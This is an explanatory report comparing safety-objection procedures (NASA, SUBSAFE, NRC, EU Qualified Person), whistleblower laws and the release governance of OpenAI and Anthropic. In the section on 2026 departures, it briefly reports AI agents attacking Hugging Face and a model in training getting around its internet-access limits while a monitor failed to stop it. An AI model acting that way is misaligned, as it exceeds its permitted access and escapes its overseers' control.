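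At NASA, technical authority passes from the Administrator, the agency's head, through the chief engineer and the chief of safety to the directors of NASA's centres, and then to individuals on each project. The project does not fund these individuals, and the centre's management signs their performance appraisals. But under NASA's December 2024 rules, appointing a project's engineering authority requires the project manager's agreement, so a manager can help choose the person who may later have to refuse to sign off.

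Any team member can object through a procedure called Formal Dissent. The 2024 rules and the governance handbook that NASA (2020) issued set out these steps:

1. The dissenter asks specifically for the disagreement to go through the procedure.
2. Both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. Each side approves it.
3. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. In an emergency, the two sides can present the case orally and do the paperwork afterwards.
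4. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter. An official who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the officials above.
5. The dissenter can appeal, one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

Writing the disagreement down can be enough to settle it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, guidance on an earlier version of the procedure, reported that doing so makes the dispute less personal and often clarifies what the two sides disagree about.

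Under step 3, the objection to Challenger's launch would probably have gone beyond the Marshall center, where it stopped in 1986. But the objectors worked for a contractor, and the handbook binds contractors only as far as their contracts provide. A dissent must also rest on a clear rationale, "not on vague or unyielding opposition". This requirement excludes objections from people who just won't accept a decision. It can also hurt an engineer like Roger Boisjoly, who could explain why cold was dangerous but had no data to show how dangerous it was.

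The procedure also has two gaps. According to Hyde and colleagues, people can use it only after someone has made a decision, which is why NASA's doubters had nothing to dissent from for much of the Starliner dispute. The project can also go ahead during the appeal.

The 2024 text may have expired or changed. A NASA list of directives gave it an expiry date of 31 January 2026, extended while a successor awaited approval. Another NASA list gave the governance handbook an expiry date of 30 June 2025. NASA often extends such dates, and technical authority has continued past both. NASA reported that in February 2026 its outside safety panel named technical authority among the main challenges that needed attention.

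### SUBSAFE

The American nuclear submarine Thresher sank off Cape Cod on 10 April 1963 with 129 men aboard, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. She was on a test dive after months in a shipyard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room.

Volunteers who studied the inquiry's papers, many of which the Navy released only after a 2019 lawsuit, also blame the novelty of the design. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they point out that Thresher's test depth was 1,300 feet, while other American submarines built since the Second World War were limited to 700. They believe the Navy had not tightened its specifications, repairs and quality checks fast enough to match.

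The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, the same year. The programme covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that let a flooding submarine get back to the surface. For these parts, the Navy divides authority among three groups:

- The programme manager controls the budget and the schedule.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether any departure from them is acceptable.
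- The safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements and audits the shipyards.

A Navy programme manager who is running late can choose among the options that the technical authority has found acceptable, but cannot approve an exception alone. The Columbia board later wanted a similar arrangement for NASA. A joint NASA and Navy study, published about six weeks before Columbia was lost, had already singled out the Navy's sparing use of waivers and its separate office for checking compliance (NASA, 2002).

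SUBSAFE also requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact, based on observation, measurement or testing, that somebody else can verify. For example, a shipyard that replaces a valve in a seawater pipe needs records of what the valve is made of, who fitted it, and how it performed under pressure. If the material record is missing, the valve is not certified, even if the fitter is sure it is sound. Anyone who later opens that pipe has to document the work and restore the certification.

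So a safety officer only has to point to the missing record, not show that the valve will fail. This rule would have kept the air taxi with the broken test chamber on the ground.

From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. SUBSAFE is not the only reason for the improvement. Many of the submarines lost earlier were small and primitive, and crews are now better trained. The Navy also operates the submarines it certifies and has no competitor trying to get to sea first, which makes it easier to wait for a missing record.

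Discipline has slipped even in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which remains in use. In testimony from 2003, reproduced by SpaceRef, the Navy described earlier reviews that had found "a generally lax attitude toward aspects of submarine configuration". One lesson it drew was that safety and quality staff need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

### Dissent inside a nuclear regulator

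The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. If its own staff think an approval is unsafe, they can dissent through one procedure before the decision and another afterwards.

Before the agency issues a document such as a safety evaluation, several employees normally have to sign that they concur. Under a 2014 directive, an employee who disagrees can file a non-concurrence with written reasons. The employee's supervisor comments, and the people responsible for the document reply in writing and may change it. The official who signs the document then decides and can issue it over the objection, but the objection and the reply stay on file with it, and the employee can ask for them to be made public.

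After the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a decision, an employee who disagrees can file a differing professional opinion. Under a 2015 directive, the agency appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, usually to the NRC's top staff official. The original decision normally stands in the meantime.

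Michael Peck used the second procedure in 2013. As the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, he had concluded that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the reactors should stop running until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The panel and the managers disagreed, and Peck lost the final appeal in 2014. The plant kept running. No such earthquake has come, but this doesn't show who was right, since a large earthquake on a given fault may be centuries away. The procedure did produce a written technical answer that the public could read.

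An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to reorganise and to decide on licences faster. The reorganisation may change the directives of 2014 and 2015, and a faster schedule leaves less time to answer a non-concurrence before the document is due.

### The Qualified Person

European medicines law comes closest to giving an employee a veto. A 2001 directive, which carried over a rule from the 1970s, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. The job normally requires a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a similar subject, and at least two years' experience in a licensed factory.

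A company may sell a batch of tablets only after the Qualified Person has certified it in a register. Before certifying the batch, the Qualified Person has to make sure that the factory made and tested it according to the law and the product's approved specification. This usually means reviewing the production records, the laboratory results and any departures from the normal process. The register must stay available to government inspectors for at least five years.

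If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, the managing director cannot sign instead unless the director has the same qualifications and holds the position. The directive allows a licence holder to serve as the company's own Qualified Person, so a small drug company could in principle have the same arrangement as OceanGate, where Stockton Rush judged his own risks.

The company chooses the Qualified Person and pays their salary. It could dismiss one who refuses too often, but its manufacturing licence depends on having a replacement, and it must tell the regulator at once if the change is unexpected. An inspector may then ask why the last one left. The Qualified Person also takes a risk by giving in, because member states can suspend one who neglects the job. By contrast, OceanGate could replace David Lochridge without telling anyone when he refused to authorise crewed dives in the Titan.

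The directive was due for replacement under a reform that the European Commission proposed in 2023, but the proposal kept the Qualified Person.

The Qualified Person's veto works partly because the question is narrow. A regulator has already approved the medicine, and the Qualified Person only has to decide whether the latest batch matches what was approved. Nobody can compare a new submersible or spacecraft with an approved specification in this way, so an official with a similar veto over one would have to rely much more on judgement, and managers could dispute refusals more easily.

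### The four arrangements compared

| | NASA | SUBSAFE | NRC | Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the objector? | The agency, with money from outside the project. The project manager concurs in the choice of engineering authority | The Navy, outside the programme manager's control | The agency whose decision is in dispute | The manufacturer, but the law sets the qualifications |
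| Does silence mean stop or go? | Stop if a technical authority has not signed. Go if other staff say nothing | Stop | Stop while a required signature or a reply to a non-concurrence is missing. Otherwise go | Stop |
| Who must answer in writing? | The manager who decides on the dissent | Whoever wants an exception must justify it | The officials responsible for the document or decision | Nobody. The refusal is enough |
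| Who hears an appeal? | Each higher level, up to the Administrator | More senior Navy officials | A senior manager after a panel review, then usually the top staff official | The directive provides for none |
| Are outsiders told? | The procedure does not require it | Not routinely | Often, if the employee asks | Inspectors can read the register |

Ordinary staff at NASA and the NRC have a right to an answer to their safety objections. Under SUBSAFE and the medicines directive, work cannot proceed without approval, so those who want to go ahead must persuade someone to give it. NASA's technical authorities fall between these two arrangements, because a release needs their signature but their superiors can settle the matter without them.

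### What would it cost to heed every objection?

Overruling safety objections can be a mistake even if most of them turn out to be wrong, which is the argument managers often give for overruling them. Some invented numbers illustrate this.

An organisation makes 1,000 releases, and 5 per cent of them have a flaw that will cause a fatal disaster. Staff object to 80 per cent of the flawed releases and to 10 per cent of the sound ones.

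| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff object | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Staff do not object | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 objections, about 30 per cent, are right, so a manager who has dealt with a few dozen will remember mostly false alarms. But an objection raises the chance of a fatal flaw from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. When nobody objects, the chance is about 1 per cent.

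Now suppose the organisation delays every release that draws an objection, and that engineers always find and fix any flaw during the delay. The organisation then has 135 delays and avoids 40 disasters. Heeding every objection is worthwhile if one disaster costs more than 135 ÷ 40, or about 3.4, times as much as one delay.

Real delays are less effective. If they reveal only half of the flaws, the figure doubles to about 6.8. If it is also true that only one flawed release in ten would have ended in disaster, the figure rises to about 68. A crash that kills hundreds of people costs far more than 68 times as much as delaying an airliner by a few weeks. But for a minor product that could do little harm, heeding every objection could be a waste.

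This does not yet show that objectors should have a veto, because a manager who only receives advice might be able to pick out the good objections. Go back to delays that always work, and let a disaster cost as much as 100 delays. An excellent manager heeds 36 of the 40 correct objections and only 45 of the 95 false alarms:

| Policy | Delays | Disasters | Total cost, counted in delays |
|---|---|---|---|
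| Ignore every objection | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Advice to an excellent manager | 81 | 14 | 1,481 |
| Veto | 135 | 10 | 1,135 |

Compared with the veto, letting the manager decide avoids 54 delays but allows four more disasters. That is better only if a disaster is less than 13.5 times as bad as a delay. For a very dangerous system, the veto is therefore better even if the manager has remarkably good judgement. Where the harm is smaller, making the objection advisory may be better.

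A real manager's judgement is also likely to be worse than this, because the manager answers for a delay straight away, whereas a disaster may come years later, under a different manager, or not at all.

### Abuse, timidity and erosion

Someone with a veto could use it to win an unrelated argument or to avoid blame. Nobody blames an inspector when a good product reaches the market late, so a cautious inspector may keep asking for more tests. In the example, if staff with a veto objected to half of all sound releases, there would be 515 delays and the total cost would rise to 1,515. That is slightly worse than having staff only advise the excellent manager, but still far better than ignoring everyone.

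Two remedies are to require written reasons and to let someone outside the project hear an appeal. Hyde and colleagues describe a related problem at NASA, which they call "churn". It includes people holding up decisions by threatening to file a dissent they never file, and people continuing to argue after they lose. A formal procedure at least lets managers ask the objector to file or move on.

In this example, timid reviewers do more damage than obstructive ones. An engineer may raise a doubt freely if a manager will make the decision, but hesitate if the same doubt would stop a billion-dollar launch. If a veto made staff so careful that they objected to only 60 per cent of flawed releases and 4 per cent of sound ones, delays would fall to 68, but disasters would rise to 20, and the total cost would be 2,068. The veto would then produce a worse result than freely given advice.

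SUBSAFE reduces the fear of refusing by making refusal routine. An inspector can refuse because a record is missing, without accusing anyone of risking lives. NASA's technical authorities more often have to decide whether an unusual risk is acceptable, so a refusal is a personal judgement that colleagues can dispute.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) makes the more basic criticism that an organisation can complete every safety process and still have a disaster. They recommend that objections receive a written reply and go up through a chain that is not under pressure to release. They also argue that people at NASA, Boeing and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled through the proper processes. That describes the FAA's rudder cable dispute well. It fits MCAS less well, because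 the Boeing engineers who noticed its faults mostly asked questions and accepted the answers. Of the four arrangements, only a SUBSAFE-style demand for evidence might have helped much there, because it would have made someone produce a test result instead of a colleague's assurance.

A technical authority can also remain independent on paper after losing the money and staff it needs. In 2018, some 15 years after the loss of Columbia, NASA approved a plan to work out the minimum technical authority that needed independent funding, and to look for gaps (NASA, 2018). According to *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), the agency's safety panel said in its report for 2025 that technical authority depends on independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders.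 The panel worried that departing staff, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight of its commercial partners, which the Starliner investigation had also found to be weak. SpaceQ reported that budget cuts would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960.

NASA's rules forbid retribution against dissenters, but they only work if staff believe managers will follow them. FLYING's *NASA personnel warn of ‘dire’ consequences of proposed cuts* (2025) reported that more than 280 current and former employees signed a public letter of dissent in July 2025 against cuts and policy changes they thought endangered safety. NASA's press secretary responded by attacking the group that had collected the signatures. More than half of the signers withheld their names, saying they feared retaliation.

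## What can an objector do when the internal route fails?

An employee whose managers have rejected a safety objection, and who has no appeal left, can report it to a regulator, tell a legislature or the press, or resign and speak publicly. American law gives the most protection to people who report to a regulator, but it mainly protects them from punishment and rarely obliges anyone to act on the warning. It also works best when someone has broken a rule, and the dangers of a new technology often arise without anyone breaking one.

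### Reporting to a regulator

A regulator can examine confidential documents and may have the power to stop a release. The United States has no general law that protects private employees who take concerns to a regulator. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, enforces 25 laws against retaliation, most of them for particular industries or subjects. AIR21, passed in 2000, covers aviation.

OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* explains that AIR21 covers employees of airlines, certified aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers. These employees may report an alleged violation of aviation safety law to their employer or the federal government, and may refuse work that they reasonably believe would break that law. The employer may not fire, demote or threaten them for doing either, or punish them in subtler ways, such as isolating or mocking them.

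An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous but legal is in a weaker position than one who can point to a violation. At Boeing, people who noticed the faults in MCAS were told that the system had not really violated any requirement.

### How an AIR21 complaint proceeds

Suppose an engineer at an aircraft factory tells the FAA in March that colleagues are skipping inspections, and the company fires the engineer in May, citing missed deadlines.

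1. The engineer has 90 days from learning of the dismissal to complain to OSHA.
2. OSHA investigates only if the engineer can make an initial case that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company can respond and present witnesses. The Federal Register (2003) gives 60 days for this stage.
3. If OSHA finds retaliation and the two sides do not settle, it orders a remedy. Otherwise it dismisses the complaint.
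4. Either side can ask for a full hearing before a judge at the Department of Labor, then appeal to a review board and finally to a federal court. There is no jury, as the National Law Review points out.

The standard of proof favours the employee. The engineer must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then loses unless it has "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Records showing that it had fired others for missing similar deadlines might be enough.

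An engineer who wins a retaliation case can get the job back, along with lost pay, legal costs and damages for distress or a harmed reputation. The damages have no upper limit. Whistleblower Network News' *DOL Orders Reinstatement of Helicopter Mechanic Who Blew Whistle on Safety Concerns* reports that OSHA ordered an air ambulance company to reinstate a mechanic and pay more than $30,600 in lost wages and $25,000 in damages. A judge awarded an airline pilot $500,000 in 2020, according to Zuckerman Law's *Air Safety Risks as Air Travel Resumes*.

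### How often complaints succeed

Such victories are rare. Adding up the annual figures that OSHA published for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023 gives these results:

| Outcome at OSHA | AIR21 | All the retaliation laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 13 (3%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 3,097 (16%) |
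| Employee took the case to court instead | 0 | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 484 | 19,003 |

OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, which brings the success rate under AIR21 to about 19 per cent. But the figures don't show how much each employee received, and some employees may have settled because they could not afford to continue. Some of the dismissed complaints were probably weak, and others may have succeeded later before a judge. The figures also leave out people who were too frightened to complain or who missed the 90-day deadline.

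OSHA also has fewer people to investigate complaints. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by a law firm that advises employers. OSHA accepted 3,352 complaints in 2025, about a tenth more than the yearly average for 2018 to 2023. A budget proposal for 2027 would move responsibility for AIR21 and most of the other laws to a new office in the Department of Labor, along with 38 of the whistleblower staff.

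### Congress, the press or resignation

A legislative committee cannot usually halt a release, but it can demand documents and question executives in public. The House committee did both with Boeing after the two crashes. Michael Collins had already retired from the FAA when he told Congress about the dispute over the 787's batteries, so he was not risking his job there.

A journalist can publish within days. AIR21 protects reports to the employer and the federal government but does not mention the press, so an employee who talks to a reporter takes a bigger risk. The employee may also be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

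Resigning removes the threat of dismissal, but the objector loses a salary, access to the next test results and most of their influence inside the company. Contracts can restrict what they say afterwards. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned.

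After press coverage, OpenAI removed the promise from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from it, and told them they would keep their shares. Later that year it published a policy that gives staff an anonymous hotline and affirms their right to report to government agencies. Staff still have to keep the company's secrets.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

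### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, partly addresses that complaint. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, such as a company's failure to publish the safety documents that SB 53 requires. "Covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

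Nobody yet knows how many people California's AI whistleblower protections cover. They could cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group.

To count as catastrophic, the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

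- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The casualty threshold is high. The Challenger and Titan disasters together killed 12 people, which falls below it. LawAI notes that New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a danger to even one person.

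The employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who has the authority to investigate. Under the law's rules on internal reporting, which FindLaw reproduces, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must let covered employees report anonymously. It must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and every quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. At OceanGate, most of the warnings went no further than Stockton Rush, so a rule like this could have brought them to the board.

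Anonymity may not last, because a company can often guess which of a few specialists wrote a report, and SB 53 does not forbid it from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to believe the report to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under this provision if the company identified and punished them.

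Employees who sue get the same favorable standard of proof as under AIR21. A court can also order a temporary remedy before the case ends, and must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for such a company, though an employee can also win damages.

SB 53 leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, and does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger involves no violation of the law. Ganz and Koch reported in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, which should at least help it understand the reports it receives.

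Many safety disputes would never reach the threshold of catastrophic risk. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. The company said that Beiermeister had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to those concerns. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. It is unclear from the public facts who is right. Either way, a harmful chatbot feature would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

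### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and they can go to a public authority without trying the company first. An employer that then punishes them must prove it had another justification. The directive also protects relatives who might face retaliation at work, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

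Under the directive, a person can also go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The report must concern a breach of European law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a failure to do that is a breach. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in California.

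Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

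*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a separate House bill would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules. The June draft the bill came from included its own whistleblower protections.

### The public departures of 2026

Several AI researchers resigned publicly in 2026, and some of their claims are much easier to check than others. In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and pressure to set aside what matters most. It's hard to know what evidence would prove or disprove those claims. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig predicted that the company would have strong incentives to break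 its own rules. Outsiders may eventually be able to test that prediction.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 7 September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

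Two senior Anthropic researchers confirmed part of this in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried. Their posts are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but not that they are right. Nolan's article included no official reply from the company.

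Coxon's resignation added to the alarm in Washington. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks the following week about making AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions. Leaders of several large AI companies also called for slower development that week. Coxon may have had some influence, but more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a July letter asking for ways to slow down.

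David Robinson left OpenAI later in the year, after more than three years there. Robinson had supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped write the company's current rules for managing serious risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems and fixes problems as they appear, which guarantees some failures, and that AI companies use far less redundancy than nuclear power stations do. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* adds that Robinson thought staying to push for change would have been better, but found this almost impossible at the company's pace.

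According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the essay relied on two incidents that OpenAI had reported. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. The incidents are therefore not in dispute, but whether a broken culture caused them is a matter of judgement.

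OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. This has some support, since Nolan reports that OpenAI took steps to pause training while it investigated its models' unauthorised actions. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

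### The case against going outside

Some information is dangerous to publish. An account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make it, and details of a security flaw could help someone steal the model. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing sensitive information with outside security specialists, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Outsiders can't judge whether the company was protecting the public or itself unless they learn what the researchers shared.

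This is a good argument against giving technical details to a newspaper, but a weak one against giving them to a regulator that can keep them secret. It hardly applies to Robinson's essay, whose main examples were already public.

Objectors may also have incomplete information. An engineer who reports a flaw may not know that another team has fixed it. Charles Camarda knew a great deal about heat shields, but early inspections after Artemis II suggest that two of his predictions were wrong. A regulator can ask the company for the rest of the evidence, while newspaper readers usually have to decide whom to believe without it.

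Some objectors want money, revenge or a change in policy. Coxon, for example, urged other researchers to demand different conditions, so the resignation was partly a campaign. But people with such motives can still be right. AIR21 and SB 53 sensibly base the test on whether the employee had good grounds for the report, whatever their motives. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million suggests sincerity, but a sincere person can be mistaken about the risk.

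The European order seems right for most disputes. The objector goes to an authority first, and to the public if the authority does not act or the danger is imminent. But the authority has to act quickly enough to matter. OSHA had not started investigating David Lochridge's complaint almost seven months after he filed it.

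## Who can block the release of an AI model, and what has happened when staff objected?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose decides whether to release a model. Safety staff can advise against a release, but only the board of directors can reverse the decision. Anthropic divides its most important approvals among several people and bodies. Neither company gives a safety engineer a legal veto like the one a Qualified Person has in a European medicines factory, and both can change their own rules.

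OpenAI slowed work on one model in August 2026 and withheld another in September, citing its own test results both times. The public accounts of these decisions don't mention a staff objection, although news reports in November described many employees at both companies as worried about unreleased models.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have made the risk small enough. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which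 OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into fairly well defended computer networks without help. The decision on its release would go like this:

1. Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
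2. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for more research first.
3. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, what would prevent this, how well the prevention works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
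5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Unlike NASA's technical authorities, the group cannot block a decision by refusing to sign. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms.

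The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the chief executive, and the board can reverse a release decision. This is the strongest check in the framework, but it works only if the directors hear about a dispute in time, which OceanGate's directors mostly did not.

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the framework, or a concern about how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An engineer who doubts a release can therefore find out whether the advisers also had doubts. But unlike NASA's Formal Dissent procedure, the framework does not guarantee the engineer a written answer or an appeal.

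Changes to the framework go through the same process as releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that are supposed to limit his or her own decisions, unless the board intervenes.

OpenAI has also said that it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admitted the change publicly, and if its safeguards remained stronger than the other developer's. Withholding a model prevents less harm if anyone can already use a rival's similar model to attack a power grid. But OpenAI would be judging how much harm withholding its model would prevent while it was losing customers to that rival.

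The 2023 version of the framework looked stricter than the 2025 version. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI could release only models whose risk scored "medium" or lower, and that the board had a veto. But that score took safeguards into account, so the difference is smaller than it seems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the two versions and calls the newer one better organised. It also welcomes the attention to the risks of models that OpenAI's own staff use, but concludes that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

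Laws now require OpenAI to publish some of its rules. In May 2026 it produced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI must take material changes to this document to the board's safety committee and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days, which makes it harder for the company to change its rules quietly. For release decisions, however, the document refers readers back to the 2025 framework, and the chief executive still makes those decisions.

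### A framework in the middle of a rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds and that most of its text dated from 2023.

OpenAI has since described parts of its new practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It wants this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls that an aspiration because new abilities are hard to predict.

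In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review between stages. The company added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every release, although the 2025 framework requires it to review every release covered by that framework. By early December OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework, so the 2025 rules on who decides were still the latest available.

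### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

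The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible breaches. An employee who thought a release was premature could argue that the company had not met a written condition.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of this, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

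Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act, and doubted that it could build the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets public goals, which it describes as targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. The policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

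In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision, thinks the earlier specific commitments were a mistake.

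Karnofsky has a point, since a promise is worth little if the company will drop it under pressure, and it is better to admit this. But the change leaves objectors worse off. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, an inspector only has to point to a missing record, and under Anthropic's old policy an employee could similarly point to a missing safeguard. Now an employee can embarrass the company for missing a public goal, but the company may still be following its policy.

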